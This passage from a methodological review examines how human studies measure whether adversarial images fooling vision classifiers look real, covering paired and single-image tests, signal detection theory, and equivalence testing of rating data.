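which is almost exactly the published figure for cAdv. The real share of such choices is unknown, but a score of 47.6% from unrelated pairs is much weaker evidence of realism than the same score from matched pairs.

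Pairing an image with its own source removes this problem, because the alteration is the only difference between them. But it also shows people the original, which onlookers such as the guards in the disguise example don't see. A recoloured wall that looks fine alone may look wrong next to the original. Unrelated pairs are more realistic for such onlookers, but they need a question about alteration and a careful balance of subjects. With synthesised images, researchers have to use unrelated pairs.

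### What a score of 50% can hide

If an attacker convincingly turns someone's black hair blonde, everyone who sees the two photographs side by side will notice the difference. But neither photograph looks less reasonable than the other, so people choose each about half the time. A score near 50% on a question about preference therefore doesn't mean the change is invisible. This applies to Qiu and colleagues' attack, which edits attributes like hair colour, and to cAdv, which tries to recolour things such as umbrellas that could plausibly be any colour.

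Asking which image is altered helps, because people then look for traces of editing instead of judging appeal. But it doesn't entirely solve the problem, because people can see that the hair colour differs without knowing which colour is the original.

Researchers could test whether a change is visible at all by showing three images, two identical copies of the source and one altered version, and asking for the odd one out. Guessing would give 33% correct answers, and people would find the blonde nearly every time. None of the attack studies described here does this. *SSTA* (2023) comes close by placing an image identified as clean on the left and asking whether the images on the right are the same as it. Some are exact copies, which serve as a control.

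An odd-one-out test is too strict for most unrestricted attacks, which are designed to allow visible changes. It would be the right test for a claim that people can't see any difference. Preference scores are sometimes taken as evidence for that claim.

An average can also hide images that people find easy to tell apart. In the colouring study, participants preferred some recoloured pictures to the real photographs, often because the photograph had poor white balance and the program had given it more typical colours, while other fakes never fooled anyone. If people choose half of an attack's images 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the average is 50%, even though no image is at chance. Publishing each image's score would reveal this.

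A forced choice also can't distinguish people who find two images equally good from people who disagree strongly about which is better. *Human vs Objective Evaluation of Colourisation Performance* (2022) avoids this by having people score each image for naturalness, which lets them give both the same score.

### Wording, viewing time and practice

A second paired test of the cAdv attack gave a very different result. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) compares cAdv with three other colour attacks and a new attack built on a diffusion model.

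In *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, annotators saw each altered image next to its original and had to pick the "computer-modified photo". They wrongly chose the original in 16.9% of cases with cAdv, compared with the 47.6% that Bhattad and colleagues report. With the most visible of the colour attacks, they did so in only 2.6% of cases.

The new attack did better, fooling people 25.4% to 31.2% of the time depending on its strength. At its strongest setting, it fooled the model it was made against 91.3% of the time, close to cAdv's 93.3%, and fooled people 25.4% of the time, compared with 16.9% for cAdv. This comparison is fair in Song and colleagues' sense, although even these images fooled people well under 50% of the time.

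Several differences between the studies could explain cAdv's drop from 47.6% to 16.9%. The second study asked about modification instead of realism, used matched pairs, drew photographs from many more classes, and mentions no limit on viewing time. Its altered images should have been harder to detect, however, because the attack only had to cause some wrong label, which usually takes smaller changes than aiming for a particular one, as Bhattad and colleagues did. The question and the pairing probably account for much of the drop, but no study has varied them one at a time. Fazlija and colleagues' later ratings of single images were also unfavorable to cAdv.

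| Study | What people had to pick | Viewing time | Other image | Altered image passed as real or preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colorful Image Colorization* | The one with fake colours | 1 second each | Own source | 32% |
| Song and colleagues | The synthesised one | Not stated | Unrelated | 22–23% |
| *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* | The computer-modified one | Not stated | Own source | 25–31% (new attack), 17% (cAdv) |
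| *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* | The more realistic one | 2 seconds | Own source | 47% |
| Qiu and colleagues | The more reasonable-looking one | 2 seconds | Own source | 39–45% |
| Bhattad and colleagues | The realistic one | 3 seconds | Apparently unrelated | 43–48% |

The studies that asked people to find the fake all report scores of 32% or less, while those that asked for the more realistic or reasonable image all report 39% or more for their own attacks. Because the attacks also differ, the table doesn't prove that the wording caused this gap, but the gap is a good reason not to rank attacks across the two groups.

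Viewing time should also matter, because people may notice a strange colour in two or three seconds but miss a small patch of distorted texture. *SSTA* gives participants 100 seconds per image and lets them zoom in. Short viewing times are realistic for images that people would scroll past, but an attack that has to fool an inspector should be tested with longer ones.

Practice with feedback probably makes people better at spotting fakes by teaching them what to look for. The colouring study included it, but the table's descriptions of the later attack studies don't mention any. People may also learn without feedback, and *Human vs Objective Evaluation of Colourisation Performance* raises the concern that participants could come to recognise the real photograph and favour it. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants practised on two clean images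 and two with obvious noise. This makes the task clear, but it may also make people more forgiving of subtle changes.

Repeating the same procedure may not give the same numbers. *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors* (2017) reuses the colouring test and warns that its results may differ on an absolute scale from earlier rounds. The original researchers posted all their sessions at the same time and assigned workers at random, so every program had similar judges. Comparisons within one such study are much safer than comparisons between papers.

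Some recent attack papers use single images instead of pairs but keep the 50% benchmark. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight participants judged one image at a time as original or modified, and the paper gives 50% as the chance level. Participants called 57.0% of the images from the least detectable attack original, compared with 91.5% of the untouched images. They were clearly still telling many of the altered images apart from originals, even though 57.0% is above the stated chance level. Converting between paired and single-image scores requires extra assumptions.

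## Asking people whether a single image is real

Outside a laboratory, people who see an adversarial image usually have nothing to compare it with. Researchers can imitate this by showing one image at a time and asking whether it is real or altered. Two groups that are equally good at spotting alterations can give very different answers if one group needs an image to look odder before calling it altered.

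### Two protocols from research on image generators

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) introduced two widely used versions of this test, designed for image generators rather than attacks. Workers on Mechanical Turk see images one at a time, half from the generator and half from its training data, and label each one real or fake.

In the timed version, the first image appears for 500 milliseconds. Each correct answer shortens the next exposure and each mistake lengthens it, within a range of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Four patterns of visual noise immediately follow each image so that people can't keep studying an afterimage. Each worker completes three rounds of 150 images, and the score is the most common exposure time in each round, averaged over the rounds. A higher score means that people need more time to recognize the generator's images as fake.

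The procedure should settle at the exposure time where people are right 75% of the time. The paper gives the steps as 10 milliseconds up and 30 down. If every answer changes the exposure time, those steps would settle where people are right only 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Swapping the steps gives exactly 75%, so the paper probably has them reversed.

On small images of celebrities' faces, the generator StyleGAN scored 439 milliseconds and its predecessor ProGAN scored 364. Two other generators, BEGAN and WGAN-GP, both scored close to the 100-millisecond minimum, so the timed test couldn't rank one above the other.

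In the simpler, untimed version, each worker judges 50 real and 50 fake images, and the score is the share of all 100 that they get wrong. It costs about \$60 per generator, compared with \$360 for the timed version, and it distinguished the two generators that had tied, with error rates of 10.0% for BEGAN and 3.8% for WGAN-GP. Zhou and colleagues tell workers that half the images are fake because they think workers would otherwise learn the ratio from each other on online forums, and some would start with different expectations from others. Workers earn two cents for every correct answer, whether the image is real or fake.

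Fazlija and colleagues criticise these protocols for lacking appropriate participant filters. Zhou and colleagues do have an entry test, which requires workers to correctly classify at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the fakes. This should exclude people who click at random, but it doesn't check for colour blindness. It also excludes attentive people who are bad at spotting fakes, so the scores probably come from viewers who are better at it than average.

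### What people miss in a glimpse

Very short exposures make people worse at recognising ordinary objects as well as at spotting fakes. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) deliberately used such exposures in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They showed 38 people images for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten noise patterns, and had them choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People make mistakes at this speed even with clean images, so a small influence from an attack can show up as a change in accuracy.

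Elsayed and colleagues used a norm-bounded attack and capped the change at 32 per pixel, which they intended to be noticeable but too small to change the class for someone with unlimited time. As a control, some images carried the same kind of adversarial pattern turned upside down, because any disturbance might lower accuracy when people see an image only briefly. They found that attacks that worked across many computer vision models also influenced people's answers.

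These were label judgements, but detection studies need a control just as much. If people miss most of the alterations in images shown for a tenth of a second, the result means little unless they have also judged unaltered images under the same conditions.

### Sensitivity and threshold

In the untimed test, people called 62.2% of StyleGAN's small faces and 60.7% of the photographs real, so the fakes were about as convincing as the photographs. People answered "real" about 61% of the time overall, although they knew that half the images were fake.

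Signal detection theory treats viewers' ability to distinguish real from altered images separately from their readiness to answer "altered". Suppose a number represents how suspicious each image looks to the viewer. On a suitable scale, the numbers for real images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The numbers for altered images follow the same curve, shifted upwards by an amount $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"). The viewer says "altered" whenever the number is above a personal threshold $c$.

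The distance $d'$ is the viewer's sensitivity. If it is 0, real and altered images look equally suspicious and nobody can tell them apart. The threshold determines the viewer's response bias, a leaning towards one answer regardless of the image. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Then

$$\text{real images called real} = \Phi(c), \qquad \text{altered images called real} = \Phi(c-d')$$

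and, with $\Phi^{-1}$ as the inverse function,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{real called real}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{altered called real})$$

The threshold cancels out of the last formula only because the formula uses both rates. From the rate for altered images alone, readers can't tell whether the attack was good or the participants readily call images real.

A neutral threshold lies halfway between the two curves, at $c = d'/2$. People then make mistakes equally often on real and altered images, and their share of correct answers is $\Phi(d'/2)$. When people see a pair with one real and one altered image, they don't need a threshold. They pick the image that looks more suspicious, so they are wrong only when the real one does. The difference between two independent impressions has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the share of correct answers in pairs is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$. The same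 person looking at the same images therefore scores higher on pairs.

### One set of images, three fooling rates

When Song and colleagues paired their synthesised digits with real ones, people picked the synthesised digit 76.8% of the time for one of the two defences. Since $\Phi(0.73) \approx 0.768$, this implies

$$d' \approx 0.73 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.04$$

The same people should judge single images correctly $\Phi(0.52)$ of the time, or about 70%, if their threshold is neutral. The table shows the expected results for the same digits if people were more or less suspicious.

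| Threshold $c$ | Real images called real | Altered images called real | Correct answers, half of images altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (suspicious) | 50% | 15% | 67% |
| 0.52 (neutral) | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 1.0 (trusting) | 84% | 49% | 68% |
| 1.5 (very trusting) | 93% | 68% | 63% |

People thus mistake the same digits for real ones 23% of the time in pairs, 30% of the time singly with a neutral threshold, and 49% of the time singly with a threshold of 1.0. People with the 1.0 threshold would still pick the fakes out of pairs more than three times in four, so the 49% doesn't show that they can't spot the fakes, as a result near 50% would in a paired test, where it means guessing.

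The overall share of correct answers varies much less, staying between 63% and 70% for all four thresholds. This is an advantage of Zhou and colleagues' untimed score, which counts mistakes on real and fake images together.

### When the conversion goes wrong

The conversion assumes that suspicion varies as much among real images as among altered ones. Attacks can easily break this assumption by leaving some images almost untouched and ruining others. Suppose half of an attack's images look exactly like real ones and the other half are obviously altered. People would be right in 75% of pairs, which converts to a $d'$ of 0.95. For a very trusting audience with a threshold of 1.5, the conversion predicts that 71% of the altered images pass as real, but only 47% would, because the ruined half never passes.

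It also assumes that the impressions from the two images in a pair are independent. This is plausible for Song and colleagues' test, because Song and colleagues matched each synthesised digit with a randomly chosen real one. It is much less plausible when people see an altered photograph next to its own source. Both versions share the same subject, lighting and camera faults, so whatever makes one look odd makes the other look odd too, and the alteration stands out. If the two impressions have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of correct answers rises to

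$$\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

With $d' = 1.04$ and a correlation of 0.5, people would be right in 85% of pairs instead of 77%. Applying the ordinary formula to that 85% would overestimate how easily people spot the alteration in a single image.

Pooling answers from different people causes an error in the opposite direction. If two viewers both have a $d'$ of 2, but one has a threshold of 0 and the other a threshold of 2, together they call 74% of real images and 26% of altered ones real, which gives a pooled $d'$ of only 1.28. Calculating $d'$ for each person and then averaging is safer, but it requires more answers per person, and papers rarely publish the data needed to do it.

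The formulas can't correct for differences in viewing time, question or practice. The 70% is a prediction for the people in Song and colleagues' study if they did a single-image version of the same task. It would be useful for planning a single-image study, but researchers would still need to run the study.

### What moves the threshold

Participants have good reason to adjust their threshold to the share of altered images they expect. If a share $q$ of the images is altered, and people want to be right as often as possible, the best threshold is

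$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

When half the images are altered, the logarithm is zero and the threshold is neutral. For the digits with a $d'$ of 1.04, the threshold rises to about 1.58 if a quarter are altered, and 71% of the altered digits pass as real, compared with 6% if three quarters are altered. Real participants probably don't adjust this perfectly, but a researcher could still raise an attack's fooling rate considerably by showing more untouched images and telling participants that there are more.

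Instructions and rewards can also shift the threshold for calling an image fake. A warning about common tricks should lower it, and a penalty for rejecting genuine photographs should raise it. Zhou and colleagues' disclosed ratio and equal rewards both favour a neutral threshold. Even so, their workers leaned towards "real" with StyleGAN's small faces and towards "fake" with BEGAN's, where they rejected 13.8% of the photographs but accepted only 6.2% of the fakes.

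A fooling rate measured with half the images altered is also a poor guide to ordinary life, where most people expect altered images to be rare and would presumably miss many more of them. This difference in expectations shouldn't change which of two attacks is harder to spot, though, if the same people judge both.

### Fooling rates next to their baselines

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could tell real eyeglass patterns from generated ones when judging each pattern on its own. Their attack trains a generator to draw coloured patterns for eyeglass frames that make a face recognition system fail to recognise the wearer or mistake them for someone else. The researchers told 301 people in the United States that the team was developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns. Each person then labelled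 15 "real" and 15 attack patterns, in random order, as real or algorithmically generated.

People marked 47% of the attack patterns and 61% of the real patterns as real. Sharif and colleagues compare the 47% with the 61%, rather than with 50% or 100%, because none of the pictures looked like photographs of actual glasses, so people often didn't mark even the real patterns as real. They consider an attack pattern inconspicuous if people call it real as often as they do a real one. The 61% depended on the attack patterns in the set, because people were less willing to call the real patterns real when the attack patterns were inconspicuous.

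The table shows $d'$, calculated with the formula, for this study, Zhou and colleagues' untimed test and the single-image test from *Latent Transfer Attack*. The last column converts $d'$ into the expected score on pairs of unrelated images.

| Images | Real called real | Fake or altered called real | $d'$ | Expected correct in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, small faces | 60.7% | 62.2% | −0.04 | 49% |
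| Eyeglass patterns | 61% | 47% | 0.35 | 60% |
| ProGAN, small faces | 65.6% | 46.2% | 0.50 | 64% |
| StyleGAN, large faces | 73.2% | 28.4% | 1.19 | 80% |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* | 91.5% | 57.0% | 1.20 | 80% |

*Latent Transfer Attack* has a higher fooling rate than the eyeglasses, 57% against 47%. Accounting for the baselines reverses the order by a wide margin, because participants in *Latent Transfer Attack* trusted nearly everything, including the originals. The $d'$ values are probably somewhat too low because they come from pooled answers, and the studies differ in too many other ways for a precise ranking.

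In the eyeglasses study, Sharif and colleagues report a significant gap between real and attack patterns (p < 0.01), and another between their attack and an older one, whose patterns people marked as real only 31% of the time in the digital version. Fazlija and colleagues nonetheless include this study in their complaint about missing statistical significance. Sharif and colleagues' test treats all the answers as independent, although each person gave 30. This seems unlikely to matter with 301 people and gaps of 14 and 18 points.

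Sharif and colleagues interpret some of their other results more generously. They take an odds ratio of 1.71 to mean that people are 1.71 times as likely to call a real pattern real, but people called real patterns real 61% of the time and attack patterns 47%, a ratio of only 1.3. They also note that people called the best 26% of the digital attack patterns real more than 60% of the time, as they did with the best half of the real patterns. If the attack patterns were as convincing overall, about half of them would have passed 60%. The best patterns are the relevant ones because an attacker needs only one good pair of glasses, but Sharif and colleagues chose them using the same ratings, so some may have scored well by chance. People also judged flat patterns, whereas a guard would see a person wearing the glasses.

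Choosing the right baseline is harder for photographs. Fazlija and colleagues recommend comparing altered images with the collection they came from, not with an ideal of photorealism. ImageNet's photographs are old, often have low resolution and odd lighting, and can look strange to a modern viewer. If people call a third of the unaltered photographs altered, the same rate for an attack's images shouldn't count against the attack. The baseline also helps explain why StyleGAN did much better with small faces than with large ones, since real photographs look less convincing too when they are 64 pixels wide.

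### Two studies that measured something else

Some related studies used a different task. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) presents ScoreAG, an attack that uses a diffusion model to alter existing images or synthesise new ones. In its human study, 60 people labelled 200 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, with "Other / I don't know" as an extra option. They were not asked whether the images were real, so the study measures whether people gave the images their intended labels, not whether they noticed the attack.

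| Images (50 of each) | Majority gave the intended label |
|---|---|
| Real, untouched | 100% |
| Real, altered by the attack | 94% |
| Synthesised, no attack | 94% |
| Synthesised, adversarial | 70% |

The third row covers ordinary images from the same kind of generator, a control that Song and colleagues' study lacked. The generator seems to account for 6 of the 30 points lost by adversarial synthesis, and the attack for the other 24.

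Kollovieh and colleagues conclude that synthesising valid adversarial images is harder than altering real ones. That may be right, but selection could produce the same gap. They kept only the synthesised images that the model misclassified, which raises the share in which the generator drew the wrong class. If the generator still drew the wrong class 6% of the time during the attack, and the model misclassified all of those images relative to the intended class but only 15% of the valid ones, about 30% of the selected images would show the wrong class, even if the attack itself caused none of these errors.

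The number of judges also makes the 70% look more precise than it is. Sixty votes per image make each label fairly reliable, but there were only 50 images, so a 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%. The order of the images may also have affected the results. To avoid bias, people saw the adversarial images before the unperturbed ones, so they had more practice with such tiny pictures by the time they reached the unperturbed set.

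*Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* includes two human studies, neither of which is a single-image test of detection. For handwritten digits, five annotators labelled 1,800 adversarial images per method. They recognised the original digit in 92.6% of the new attack's images and in 88% to 90% of those from three older attacks. These figures are close because the researchers had tuned each attack to preserve about 90% of the labels. The attacks are better compared by how often they then fooled the model, which was 100% for the new one and 25% to 30% for the others, although the new attack used a filter that discarded its failures.

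In the ImageNet study, the paired test with matched photographs, annotators had ten seconds per pair, and the attack's strongest setting fooled them 25.4% of the time. If their impressions of the two images in a pair were independent, $d'$ would be about 0.94, and 32% of the altered photographs would pass as real when shown alone, given a neutral threshold. With a correlation of 0.5, $d'$ would be 0.66 and the share would be 37%. With a threshold of 1.0, the shares would be 53% and 63%, respectively. The paired result is compatible with all four percentages, so only a study of single images can show how often the altered photographs would pass. Fazlija and colleagues later had people rate the attack's images one at a time.

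## Rating scales and tests of equivalence

A yes-or-no answer doesn't record how sure the person was. In the SCOOTER study, Fazlija and colleagues had people rate each image on a five-point scale. They then applied a statistical test that an attack passes only if people rate its images almost the same as real ones. None of the six attacks they tested passed, nor did a seventh they tested later.

### From recruitment to ratings

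Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024), in *How Real Is Real?*, describe a prototype of the study. Participants would rate each image on a slider from −100 (completely certain it was unmodified) to +100 (completely certain it was modified). The researchers chose a continuous scale because it could separate attacks that fully convince people from attacks that barely do. They couldn't calculate in advance how many participants they needed because nobody knew how large a difference to expect between real and altered images. They planned to invite 690 per attack, enough for ten ratings of each of 3,000 altered images, with a 15% buffer for careless answers.

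The study they eventually ran was much smaller and replaced the slider with five options, from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants came from Prolific, a recruitment site for paid research, where the study was titled "How good are you at detecting modified images?" They had to use a laptop or desktop computer and to have told Prolific that they spoke fluent English and were not colour-blind. Pay was about £9 an hour.

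The study began with a colour-vision test of five dotted images. Four showed a digit and one showed none, and participants who made a single mistake could not continue. The rest read an explanation of common modifications and looked at six pairs of images, each with one modified image. They had to pick the modified image in at least five pairs. Someone guessing at random would pass about 11% of the time (7 in 64).

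Participants who passed then rated 106 images in random order: 50 real photographs, 50 images altered by a single attack, and six attention checks. Failing two attention checks led to exclusion. Participants could change earlier ratings, and they could move up a leaderboard by rating more images correctly.

The table adds up the counts that Fazlija and colleagues give for the six main attacks.

| Outcome | People |
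|---|---|
| Never started, or left immediately | 54 |
| Failed the colour-vision test | 104 |
| Failed the comprehension test | 117 |
| Failed at least two attention checks | 25 |
| Had technical problems | 25 |
| Quit early | 2 |
| Completed the study and passed every check | 346 |

Excluding people who quit or had technical problems, about 18% of those who took the colour-vision test failed it, although all had said they weren't colour-blind. Fazlija and colleagues think some of them were careless, because many never chose the option "I don't see a digit". The test is still useful for studying attacks that alter colour, but its failure rate is not an estimate of how many participants were colour-blind.

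The comprehension test removed another 24% of those who reached it. It checks whether people understood the task, but it also favours people who are good at it. Someone who picks the modified image correctly in 90% of such pairs passes 89% of the time, compared with 42% for someone who does so in 70% of pairs. The final ratings therefore come from people who are better than average at the task, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' tests of image generators.

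Fazlija and colleagues checked how much this matters for one attack, cAdv, by also admitting seven people who had got only four pairs right. Including them barely changed the averages, but seven people can't do much to an average that already includes 61. The published figures imply that the seven gave altered images an average of about −1.44 and real ones about 0.64. That gap of 2.1 points is smaller than the 2.6 for the other 61, but still far too large for the attack to pass.

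Stricter checks on attention would also have made little difference. In the studies of the three colour attacks, Fazlija and colleagues tried excluding people who answered very quickly or gave long runs of identical ratings. This moved the average rating by about 0.015 points for altered images and about 0.04 for real ones.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that two averages are equal and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they observed. They call the difference significant if that probability is below 5%. Because equality is assumed from the start, a nonsignificant difference between real and altered images does not show that an attack is undetectable.

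Treating a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence would reward small studies. Suppose a researcher tests a handful of people and finds that they rate real images 0.5 points higher than adversarial ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 1.1. The difference isn't significant because the interval includes zero, but the true gap could still be a full point. With thousands of participants, a gap of 0.05 might be significant even though it is too small to matter.

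No study can show that a gap is exactly zero. *Introduction to Equivalence Testing with TOSTER*, a guide to a statistics package, explains that researchers can only rule out gaps large enough to matter. They therefore have to decide beforehand what counts as large enough. Fazlija and colleagues chose 0.2 points in either direction on a scale that spans four points.

Let $\Delta$ be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of altered ones. The method, known as two one-sided tests, starts from the assumption that the gap is too large and requires evidence against this in both directions. With $\hat\Delta$ as the observed gap and $SE$ as its standard error, the two test statistics are

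$$t_L = \frac{\hat\Delta + 0.2}{SE}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\hat\Delta - 0.2}{SE}$$

A large positive $t_L$ rules out the possibility that people rate altered images more than 0.2 points above real ones, and a large negative $t_U$ rules out a gap of more than 0.2 points in the other direction. The attack passes only if both results are significant at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

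For example, an observed gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06 gives an interval from about −0.05 to 0.15, and the attack passes. With the same gap and a standard error of 0.12, the interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.25, and the attack fails. Smaller studies tend to have larger standard errors, so they now make an attack less likely to pass rather than more likely.

An equivalence test checks for differences in both directions, but an attacker only needs altered images to be no less convincing than real photographs. If people found the altered images more convincing, the attack would still fail the test as a whole. This has not happened so far, but StyleGAN's small faces show that it could.

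### Allowing for different people and different images

These tests require a correct standard error. If 50 people each rate 50 altered images, the 2,500 ratings are not independent, because some people are more suspicious than others and some photographs look odder than others. Treating the ratings as independent would make the interval too narrow. Several earlier studies of attacks have this weakness.

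Fazlija and colleagues use a linear mixed-effects model to deal with this. In its simplest form, the rating that person $i$ gives to image $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m_j + u_i + v_j + e_{ij}$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for an altered image and 0 for a real one, $u_i$ is how generous the person is in general, $v_j$ is how real the image tends to look, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The gap $\Delta$ is then $-\beta_1$. The model estimates how much people and images vary and widens the standard error accordingly. This is especially useful here because each participant saw a different random selection of images.

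### What the ratings showed

Three of the six attacks change colours. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack shifts the hue and saturation of a whole picture but not its brightness. Fazlija and colleagues call it SemanticAdv, but this report calls it the hue-shift attack because Qiu and colleagues' attack on face recognition is also named SemanticAdv. cAdv and Natural Color Fool recolour parts of the picture. The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack mainly disturbs edges in the background, while AdvPP, the attack from *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, sharpens edges and deforms the background. ACA alters the latent so much that the result is practically a new picture.

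| Attack | Participants | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 50 | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 |
| Hue-shift attack | 74 | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 61 | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin. Fazlija and colleagues had expected more sophisticated attacks to look more convincing, and the diffusion attacks did better on the whole. But the hue-shift attack, the simplest of the six, did better than DiffAttack and both other colour attacks.

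The revised paper adds a seventh study, of the attack GA-DMI-FSA, a variant of the method that won the contest organised by Chen and colleagues. The other six attacks had full access to the victim model, while this one relies on transfer. The attacker builds each image against a group of other models, using the smallest change that works, and hopes that it also fools the victim. Only 108 images fooled the victim. Fifty people rated these images −0.518 on average and real images 0.487. The gap of 1.01 is slightly smaller than AdvPP's but still far outside the margin.

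Fazlija and colleagues make a small mistake in explaining their result. None of the six attacks reached significance in the test against a gap above 0.2, and they take this as significant evidence that the gap exceeds 0.2. Failing to rule something out doesn't prove it, as they themselves warn. The mistake is harmless here because the p-values all round to 1.000, so a test in the opposite direction would have been highly significant.

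Their conclusion that people can "easily distinguish" real images from altered ones fits some attacks better than others. Natural Color Fool's average is close to the bottom of the scale, so most people were sure that its images were modified. AdvPP's average is halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified".

Rating gaps can be roughly converted into paired scores. Dividing a gap by the typical standard deviation of the ratings estimates $d'$, the measure of how well people tell two kinds of image apart. Across all six studies, the standard deviations were 1.17 for altered images and 1.30 for real ones, so AdvPP's $d'$ is about 0.9. People with this sensitivity would pick the altered image from a pair of unrelated images about 74% of the time. The paired test in the AdvPP paper implied a $d'$ of about 0.94 at the attack's strongest setting, if people's impressions of the two images were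 independent. The attack settings and victim models differed between the two studies, so the close match is partly luck, but the results don't contradict each other.

Fazlija and colleagues report standard deviations specific to cAdv, 0.83 and 1.23, which give a $d'$ of about 2.5 and an expected 96% of correct picks. In Bhattad and colleagues' paired test, however, people chose the cAdv image as the realistic one almost half the time. The conversion is less reliable for cAdv because ratings clustered near −2 don't follow a normal distribution, but even a large error in it wouldn't reconcile the two results.

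### Why real photographs got lower ratings next to better attacks

The attacks' ranking depends on the column used. The hue-shift attack has a better average rating for altered images alone (−1.063, against −1.155 for ACA), but ACA has a smaller gap between altered images and real photographs because people in its study also rated the real photographs lower. Fazlija and colleagues call the two attacks comparable, which seems right given how close both results are.

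The average rating of the real photographs ranged from 1.029 down to 0.487, even though every study drew them from the same collection. The three lowest averages came from the studies of ACA, AdvPP and the seventh attack. When alterations are blatant, as with Natural Color Fool, participants soon learn what a modified image looks like and readily rate anything without garish colours "definitely real". Subtle alterations leave them unsure whether a normal-looking photograph is clean, so they rate it lower too. Sharif and colleagues saw the same effect with their eyeglass patterns.

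The timing supports this explanation. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA studies averaged 8.3 to 8.4 seconds per image, compared with 5.9 to 6.6 seconds in the other four studies. They apparently examined all the images more closely, including the real photographs.

The gap is therefore the better measure, for the same reason that a fooling rate needs a baseline. But the gap can also be small because unsure participants stay near the middle of the scale. If participants who had been using only the two "definitely" options switched to the two "probably" options, the gap would halve, even though they would still be sorting the images just as well. Such caution may explain part of AdvPP's small gap.

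Measuring how often a real image is rated higher than an altered one, across all possible pairs, avoids the problem. Ties count as half. The result is 50% if people can't tell the two apart and 100% if they always can. It depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't change when everyone moves from "definitely" to "probably". It also estimates how people would score in a paired test, without assuming normal distributions. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues have released all the images and more than 34,000 ratings under a licence that allows reuse, so anyone can calculate this measure.

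### Where the margin comes from

The margin of 0.2 determines what counts as undetectable. To set it, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three studies and calculated each group's average rating of real images. These averages varied most in the hue-shift study, from 0.748 to 1.114. The average for all 74 participants in that study was 0.921, so no group differed from it by as much as 0.2. Fazlija and colleagues chose this margin to allow for "typical fluctuations".

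According to *An R package and jamovi module for equivalence testing*, which describes the same statistics package, an equivalence margin should be based on the smallest effect of interest. For an adversarial attack, that would be the smallest difference in apparent realness that could give the attacker away. The range from the simulation isn't a proper basis for the margin because it measures how much an average changes when different people do the rating.

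The test already accounts for this noise through the standard error, so using it to set the margin as well counts it twice. This method also makes the standard for realism depend on the number of people in each group, although that standard should be the same for any group size. With groups of 500, the averages would have varied far less and the margin would have been much narrower, while groups of 20 would have given a wider one.

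The simulation also understates the variation it was meant to measure. For cAdv and Natural Color Fool, each group of 50 came from only 61 people, so any two groups had at least 39 members in common. When a group of $n$ comes from a pool of $N$ people, with nobody chosen twice, the spread of the averages shrinks by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{n}{N}}$$

which is 0.42 for 50 out of 61. The simulated averages for real images had standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.028 in these two studies. New groups of 50 strangers would vary by more than twice as much, with a standard deviation of a little over 0.06. The hue-shift study had the widest range largely because its pool of 74 left more room for the groups to differ.

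A gap of 0.2 may still be a reasonable threshold. If an attack left most images flawless and ruined the rest, the flawless ones would average about 0.92, as real images did in the hue-shift study, and the ruined ones would get −2. The gap would reach 0.2 when about 7% of the images were ruined. In a paired comparison, the same gap corresponds to roughly 55% correct picks. Many people would accept either figure as a definition of "practically undetectable", but that justification is independent of the simulation.

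An attack that fails badly on average might still produce many convincing images for an attacker to choose from. Checking this requires several ratings of each image. AdvPP's 2,500 ratings cover 241 images, or about ten each, which is enough for a rough estimate. Natural Color Fool's 3,050 ratings cover 1,839 images, fewer than two each. The ten ratings per image planned for the prototype would have been better for this purpose.

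### Whether fifty people are enough

Fazlija and colleagues recommend 50 participants per attack because their simulated averages were stable at that size. This shows that 50 participants are enough to establish that a bad attack fails the test. It is not known whether 50 would be enough for a good attack to pass, because no attack has come close to passing.

The seventh study gives some cause for doubt. The reported p-value for the test against a gap above 0.2 is 0.99985, which places the observed gap about 3.9 standard errors above the margin. The standard error is therefore

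$$SE \approx \frac{1.006 - 0.2}{3.9} \approx 0.21$$

The p-value for the other direction implies the same standard error. A 90% interval with this standard error extends about 0.35 points either side of the observed gap, so it can't fit inside a margin of 0.2. With that precision, the attack would have failed the equivalence test even if people had given its images the same average rating as real ones.

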